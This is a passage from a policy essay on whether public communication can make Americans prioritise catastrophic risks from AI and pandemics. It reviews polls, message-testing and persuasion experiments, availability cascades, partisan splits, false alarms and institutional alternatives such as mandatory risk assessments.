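Attention to pandemics, by contrast, surged with COVID-19 and then faded. In Gallup's monthly polls from January to July 2026, fewer than 0.5% of Americans named diseases or viruses as the country's top problem, and in March and April no respondents did.

As with AI, a substantial minority of Americans still take the worst case for pandemics seriously when asked, but almost nobody brings it up. YouGov's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025) asked Americans to pick up to three likely causes of human extinction, and 26% picked a pandemic, compared with 55% for nuclear war and 34% for climate change.

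By Gallup's measure, disease and technology received about equally little public attention in 2026, but their budgets are very different. The federal agency for health emergencies had a regular budget of $3.6 billion in 2024, 180 times the $20 million in federal AI safety grants that Shulman and Thornley mention. Present attention can't explain that difference. Biosecurity has agencies with permanent staff, companies that sell vaccines to the government, and real epidemics as evidence of the danger. AI safety has little of this. That is one reason to take seriously the proposal by Nick Penniman, of the political reform group Issue One, for a federal agency that evaluates AI systems before companies release them.

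### Will attention to AI spread to catastrophe?

The salience explanation holds up best for the issues voters noticed. They objected to data centres, and within about a year local governments, governors and candidates responded. As far as polls can show, public attention to catastrophic risk barely grew over the same period, so 2026 wasn't a full test of what such attention would achieve. The midterm results also don't show that people voted to prevent extinction.

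General anger about AI could still lead to safety rules that guard against catastrophe, even if voters are thinking about electricity bills. Hashim expects Congress to pass a bill stronger than the FRONTIER Act in the first few months of 2027, one that requires testing and government approval of the most powerful models.

There are reasons to doubt that policy will follow. Irwin, Hashim and Ford (2026) argue in *Will Democrats splinter on AI?* that the party lacks a consensus and will need policies that people can feel in their daily lives before 2028. A testing requirement that prevented a disaster without anyone noticing would not meet that need the way lower electricity bills would. Newton also points out that Congress passed no meaningful regulation of social media companies despite years of anger at them after 2016.

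Trump can also veto any bill, as Revell (2026) notes in *How Democrats' midterm gains could reshape the political landscape for AI*. Hashim's election-week count gave Democrats as many as 56 senators and 261 representatives. With those numbers, they would need votes from four Republican senators to get past a filibuster, and from 11 Republican senators and 29 Republican representatives to override a veto.

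## Can public communication make these risks count, and what can go wrong?

American voters paid more attention to AI in 2026, but mostly to data centres, jobs and electricity bills. Shulman and Thornley want people to deliberately draw attention to catastrophes. Hardly anyone gains enough personally from a safer world to work for one, so Shulman and Thornley look to altruists, who would spend their own time and money publicising the danger. This should build public support and put precautions on the policy agenda. They think longtermists suit this role and have a good chance of succeeding. They cite environmentalism as an encouraging precedent because it grew from a fringe movement into a major moral priority in about six decades. But this danger may arrive within ten years, and environmentalists could point to visible damage such as dirty rivers.

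In an online discussion of the paper, a critic doubted that cost-benefit analysis would persuade many people. The critic thought it might sway civil servants who have to apply it to routine decisions, but said that it has little effect on politicians and that many of the people who would benefit find it boring or even repellent. Thornley replied that the paper proposes a test for what governments should fund, and that campaigners can give other reasons, including longtermist ones, for a programme that passes. He added that cost-benefit analysis may have helped the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty on chemicals that damage the ozone layer, because it suggested that the US would gain even if it acted alone.

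The reply seems right, but it leaves open which other reasons would work. Researchers have tested several of them.

### Asking people to think about the long term

Shulman and Thornley rely on an experiment by Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019), in *The Psychology of Existential Risk*. Participants ranked three outcomes from best to worst: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80% of humanity, and one that kills everyone. Those who ranked them in that order then said whether the difference was greater between the first and second outcomes or between the second and third. The first difference involves four times as many deaths as the second, so anyone who chose the second was treating extinction as uniquely bad. The experiment randomly assigned participants to different versions of the question.

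| Version | British public (1,251 people) | US public (855) | Oxford students (196) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No further information | 23% | 19% | 37% |
| Catastrophe hits zebras instead of people | 44% | 35% | not tested |
| Catastrophe makes people sterile instead of killing them | 47% | 29% | not tested |
| Reminder to consider long-term consequences | 50% | 39% | not tested |
| Survivors' descendants have a very long and happy future | 77% | 67% | 77% |

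The reminder was close to an instruction, since people were told to remember that extinction would leave humanity with no future. The percentages also omit people who ranked the outcomes differently. If those people are counted as not finding extinction uniquely bad, the reminder still roughly doubled the share of British participants who found it uniquely bad, from 19% to 39%.

But this change of opinion has little effect on a cost-benefit analysis that counts only people alive today. Someone who comes to see extinction as uniquely bad has a new reason to fund refuges, but little new reason to prevent a war that would leave billions of survivors. The participants also answered a few minutes after reading the text, without having to give anything up.

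### Does talk of extinction distract from other harms?

Some critics, including the editors of *Nature* in 2023, think warnings about extinction draw attention away from the harm AI is already doing. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) tested this in three online experiments with 10,800 people, mostly Americans. Some participants read five headlines with short opening texts about AI as a threat to humanity. Others read about present harms or about AI's benefits, and a control group read nothing.

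The extinction headlines raised ratings of AI's capability to cause a catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. They had no consistent effect on concern about present harms. In the second experiment, readers of these headlines rated the impact of those harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, a result that just missed statistical significance after correction for the number of tests. In the third and largest experiment, they rated it 0.11 points higher, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

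Participants also thought AI was more likely to cause present harms than existential ones, whichever headlines they had read. This is good evidence that learning about extinction risk doesn't stop readers from caring about misinformation. It is weaker evidence about newspapers or Congress, where a hearing on one danger uses time that could have gone to another.

### Opinions change more easily than priorities

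A campaign can change people's beliefs without changing their priorities for government. In *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction* (Coleman, Caviola and colleagues, 2026), 63% of 185 Americans surveyed agreed that reducing extinction risk should be society's very highest priority. But when 251 other Americans ranked eight issues, extinction came sixth, behind healthcare, poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order, and ahead of only transport and car crashes.

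Coleman and colleagues then tried to change these priorities. In an experiment with 1,000 Americans, one group first considered a risk that would kill everyone in a city of a million people, and said how likely it would have to be before preventing it became society's top priority. Everyone then answered the same question about human extinction. Thinking about the city first lowered the median answer for extinction from 20% to 9.5%, presumably because the comparison made clear how much worse extinction would be.

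Yet it made no detectable difference when people chose between spending on extinction risk and spending on issues such as healthcare and education. On a scale from −3 to +3, where higher numbers mean a stronger preference for spending on extinction risk, this group averaged 0.64 and the control group 0.54. The experiment was large enough that an effect of more than about 0.3 points is unlikely.

Another experiment, with 568 Americans, came closer to testing Shulman and Thornley's style of argument. One group took a 10-to-15-minute lesson on multiplying the probability of a disaster by the harm it would do. Their average priority score was −0.69, almost the same as the −0.68 of people who had no lesson. The lesson seems to have lowered their estimates of the risk, since their median estimate of the chance of extinction this century was 5%, compared with 12% for the others.

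The cost-benefit case doesn't need the public to rank extinction first, though this result is discouraging for anyone who hopes they will. Governments fund many things that voters would rank sixth. The median participant in the first survey thought the world should spend 11% of its income on reducing extinction risk, while the $400 billion package would cost about 0.14% of US GDP a year. The 11% shouldn't be taken literally, because the same people thought the world was already spending 2%. The low ranking matters more for elections, since it suggests that a politician who refuses to spend the money will lose few votes.

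Longer events might have more effect than a short survey text. Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, surveyed people at an hour-long Harvard event about the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Among the 89 people who answered both before and after, the median estimate of the risk from unimpeded AI development rose from about 50% to about 70%. That jump is partly due to the wide answer bands, as the average rose only from 50.5% to 56.9% and 54 people didn't change their answer. Nine of the 15 people who knew little about the subject raised their estimate and none lowered it. None of the ten self-described experts raised their estimate, and two lowered it.

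The share who strongly agreed that AI extinction risk should be a global priority rose from 73% to 85%. But the statement put AI "alongside" pandemics and nuclear war, so people could agree without ranking any other priority lower. The audience had chosen to attend, there was no comparison group, and Soares, the speaker, was also an author of both the book and the study. The results are therefore weak evidence of how the same event would affect a random group of voters, and neither this study nor the experiments measured votes.

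### Jobs and children do better than extinction

Some advocates have concluded that campaigns should mostly avoid talking about extinction. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) wanted to know which messages about AI would make people most likely to sign a petition or contact a representative. In October 2025 they showed 1,063 Americans sets of four messages, drawn from 18 messages on six themes, and asked which were the most and least compelling. Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children, while those about weapons of mass destruction did modestly well. Existential risk came last overall, and last or second-last in most demographic groups.

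Trippenbach and colleagues think people avoid reminders of death, underestimate exponential growth, and engage more with dangers they can connect to their own lives. They consider a counterexample, the 1983 film *The Day After*, which affected public opinion about nuclear war. They answer that its viewers had seen the pictures of Hiroshima and often remembered the Second World War. If they are right, warnings about pandemics should work better than warnings about AI, because nearly everyone remembers COVID-19. This is still a guess, since the test had no separate pandemic theme.

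The method measures which messages people prefer, not how much each one persuades them, so extinction could rank last and still persuade some people. A top ranking for jobs wouldn't necessarily mean that the theme gets anyone to sign a petition. In focus groups, people cared about jobs but rarely connected the threat to politics, because they saw retraining as their own responsibility. Three messages per theme are also too few to represent it well. A single line about an AI therapist that made someone doubt reality lowered the overall score for mental health.

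The proposed strategy is to use everyday worries to draw public attention to AI, and then turn that attention into demand for stronger rules. The second step is the weak point. A parent who worries about chatbots may be satisfied with an age limit, which does nothing about engineered pathogens, and concern about extinction played little part in the local votes against data centres.

Safety testing is probably better common ground for these groups. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 86% of Americans supported independent safety standards for AI companies, while 73% were concerned about a threat to human survival. So at least 13% supported the standards for some other reason, and a campaign for standards doesn't have to persuade them that AI could cause extinction.

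### Present people, future people or value for money?

Campaigners who do want to talk about catastrophe still have to choose what reasons to give for preventing it. Neel Nanda, an AI safety researcher who doesn't really consider himself a longtermist, wanted effective altruists to leave future generations out of their introductory pitch. Effective altruists try to find out how to do the most good. Nanda (2022), in *Post 45*, argued that most of their conclusions about careers follow from two claims: AI has at least a 1% chance of causing human extinction within his lifetime, and biology has at least a 0.1% chance. Both claims sound strange to newcomers, and he thought each further strange claim would make them more likely to stop listening. He would therefore defend the risk estimates first and leave the moral philosophy for later.

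Several online commenters objected to the post. One pointed out that the basic case for longtermism takes a few sentences, while Nanda's case about AI takes more than a page. Another said that a 1% risk isn't a reason to change careers unless somebody has a good plan for lowering it, and that many people in the field think careless work could raise it. Someone already working on factory farming has an important and neglected problem, so hearing about a second one may not persuade them to switch.

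Commenters also disagreed about the cost of reducing extinction risk. One assumed that $100 billion would lower the chance of extinction by 0.1 percentage points. Counting only the 8 billion people alive today, that is $12,500 per life saved, nearly three times the commenter's figure of about $4,500 for a good malaria programme. Others thought the same reduction would cost less than $10 billion, which would make it cheaper per life saved than the malaria programme. Only donors who accept the higher cost therefore need to count future generations to justify choosing it over the malaria programme.

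A US agency would judge this spending against the amount the government accepts for saving a life, not against what charities can achieve. Even at the higher cost, and counting only Americans, the spending comes to about $300,000 per life, while the Department of Transportation would accept $14.2 million. The value-for-money argument to an agency is therefore strong without any appeal to the future. It is hard to know how the public would respond to the same argument. The lesson in expected value didn't change anyone's priorities, but it taught a method. A concrete offer, such as a given cut in risk for $1,200 per person, might do better.

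Arguments about future generations may be most useful for recruiting campaigners. Schubert and colleagues put their basic question to 28 people who considered existential risk the most important cause, and 24 of them found extinction uniquely bad without any prompting. That belief may motivate them, although they could also have picked it up from the people they work with. In public, the same argument invites the suspicion that longtermists would sacrifice the living, so it is safer to open with the danger to people alive today.

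### Fear that feeds on its own publicity

Even a successful campaign could do harm. People tend to judge a danger more likely when examples come to mind easily, as they do after a frightening story. They repeat the story, some because they now believe it and others because expressing doubt would look callous, and this produces more stories. In *Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation*, Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein (1999) call this process an availability cascade and explain that activists can start one deliberately. Such campaigns sometimes do good and sometimes do harm, and this warning applies directly to Shulman and Thornley's proposal, which is a campaign of this kind.

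One well-known example is the 1989 scare over Alar, a chemical farmers used on apples. *Controlling Availability Cascades*, a later chapter by Kuran and Sunstein (2012), lists harms ranging from inconsistent health regulations to mass anxiety about foods with no scientifically confirmed hazard.

Cascades are dangerous partly because frightened people pay little attention to probability. Sunstein and Zeckhauser (2011), in *Overreaction to Fearsome Risks*, asked people what they would pay to eliminate a cancer risk from arsenic in water. When the description was vivid, the amount didn't change even if the risk was ten times as large. In another experiment, people wanted about the same payment to accept a 1% chance of a painful electric shock as a certain one. Sunstein (2002), in *Probability Neglect*, notes that people who ignore probability may also make the opposite mistake and treat a real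 danger as if it didn't exist. A vivid campaign could move the public from neglecting a risk to overreacting to it.

Public scares can also distort cost-benefit analysis. If an agency surveyed people's willingness to pay during a scare, their answers would mostly reflect their fear at the time. Values from wage studies are less affected because agencies set them in advance.

The most likely harm is a rule that costs more than it is worth. Suppose two AI rules would each lower the yearly risk of a global catastrophe by 0.0001 percentage points, a benefit worth about $2.6 billion to Americans at current values. One costs $2 billion a year and the other $10 billion. Only the $2 billion rule is worth its cost, but frightened voters may well prefer the expensive one if it looks tougher. Regulatory review could catch the mistake if an agency wrote the rule, but not if Congress wrote the requirement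 into law.

### Party lines and false alarms

Concern about human extinction from AI has begun to divide along ideological lines. According to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, 42% of liberals and 45% of conservatives were concerned in 2023 that AI would end humanity, compared with 61% and 44% in 2026. So far the gap comes almost entirely from growing worry among liberals. But if AI safety becomes a Democratic cause, Republicans will have a reason to oppose it whatever the evidence, and AI safety programmes could lose their funding each time power changes hands.

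Different messages might limit the damage. Trippenbach and colleagues found that warnings about weapons of mass destruction appealed mainly to Trump voters and the oldest respondents, and consider children's safety a concern of both parties. The weapons message is more useful here because it is about a catastrophe.

False alarms are harder to avoid. With a constant risk of 1.85% a decade, there is a 91% chance that fifty years will pass without a global catastrophe, even if nobody takes any precautions. Someone who spent those years warning about one would look like an alarmist. A precaution that worked would also look like a response to a false alarm. Campaigners can protect themselves a little by giving the risk as a probability and not predicting dates. Another danger is that people become more confident than their knowledge justifies. After hearing about an hour of argument at the Harvard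 event, people who had known little about the subject became more confident in their risk estimates by 0.8 points on a five-point scale.

The philosopher Huw Price argues in *Big bang, low bar* (2024) that the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it has to be before people should take it seriously, so society should accept false alarms when the stakes are high. In an example he borrows from the philosopher Heather Douglas, emergency rooms accept many false alarms about heart attacks because missing a real one is so dangerous. On this view, anyone who wants to dismiss the risk of human extinction from AI bears a heavy burden of proof, and calling the warnings "fearmongering" doesn't meet it.

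This is a good argument for investigating the risk. It is a weaker argument for action that could do serious harm. A hospital's tests do little harm compared with a missed heart attack, whereas delaying a technology that might cure diseases could lead to many deaths. Hospital staff also stay patient with false alarms because they see real heart attacks every week, and nobody gets that kind of confirmation about extinction.

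### Getting by with less attention

Price points out that for familiar dangers, institutions can turn caution into routine. Pilots go through a checklist before take-off whether or not there has been a crash in the news. A standing budget, like the mandatory pandemic funding that President Biden requested, would do something similar. But Congress would first have to approve it, and Biden's request failed even while COVID-19 was still killing Americans.

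Mandatory risk assessments are cheaper and easier to pass into law. An assessment like the one the Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act requires brings the danger to officials' attention even in years when voters are thinking about something else. It would probably have more effect if the law also made the White House budget office publish a cost for each possible precaution and explain any refusal to adopt one, because officials can otherwise ignore the report without consequence.

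Kuran and Sunstein would insulate civil servants more from mass demands for new rules, and give the public an easily accessible scientific database so that people rely less on popular misperceptions. Insulation could help a pandemic office resist a panic and keep working after the public loses interest, but it would also protect an agency that is neglecting a danger.

Trippenbach and colleagues argue that when the public isn't watching an issue, elites and institutions mostly decide the outcome, and that this currently favours the technology industry in the US. The two state AI safety laws of 2025 passed without much public demand, but New York's passed in a weakened form. Working without publicity is therefore most promising where no powerful group objects and the sums are small. For example, raising the budget of the Biological Weapons Convention's office to $80 million a year would cost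 about 25 cents per American even if the US paid for all of it.
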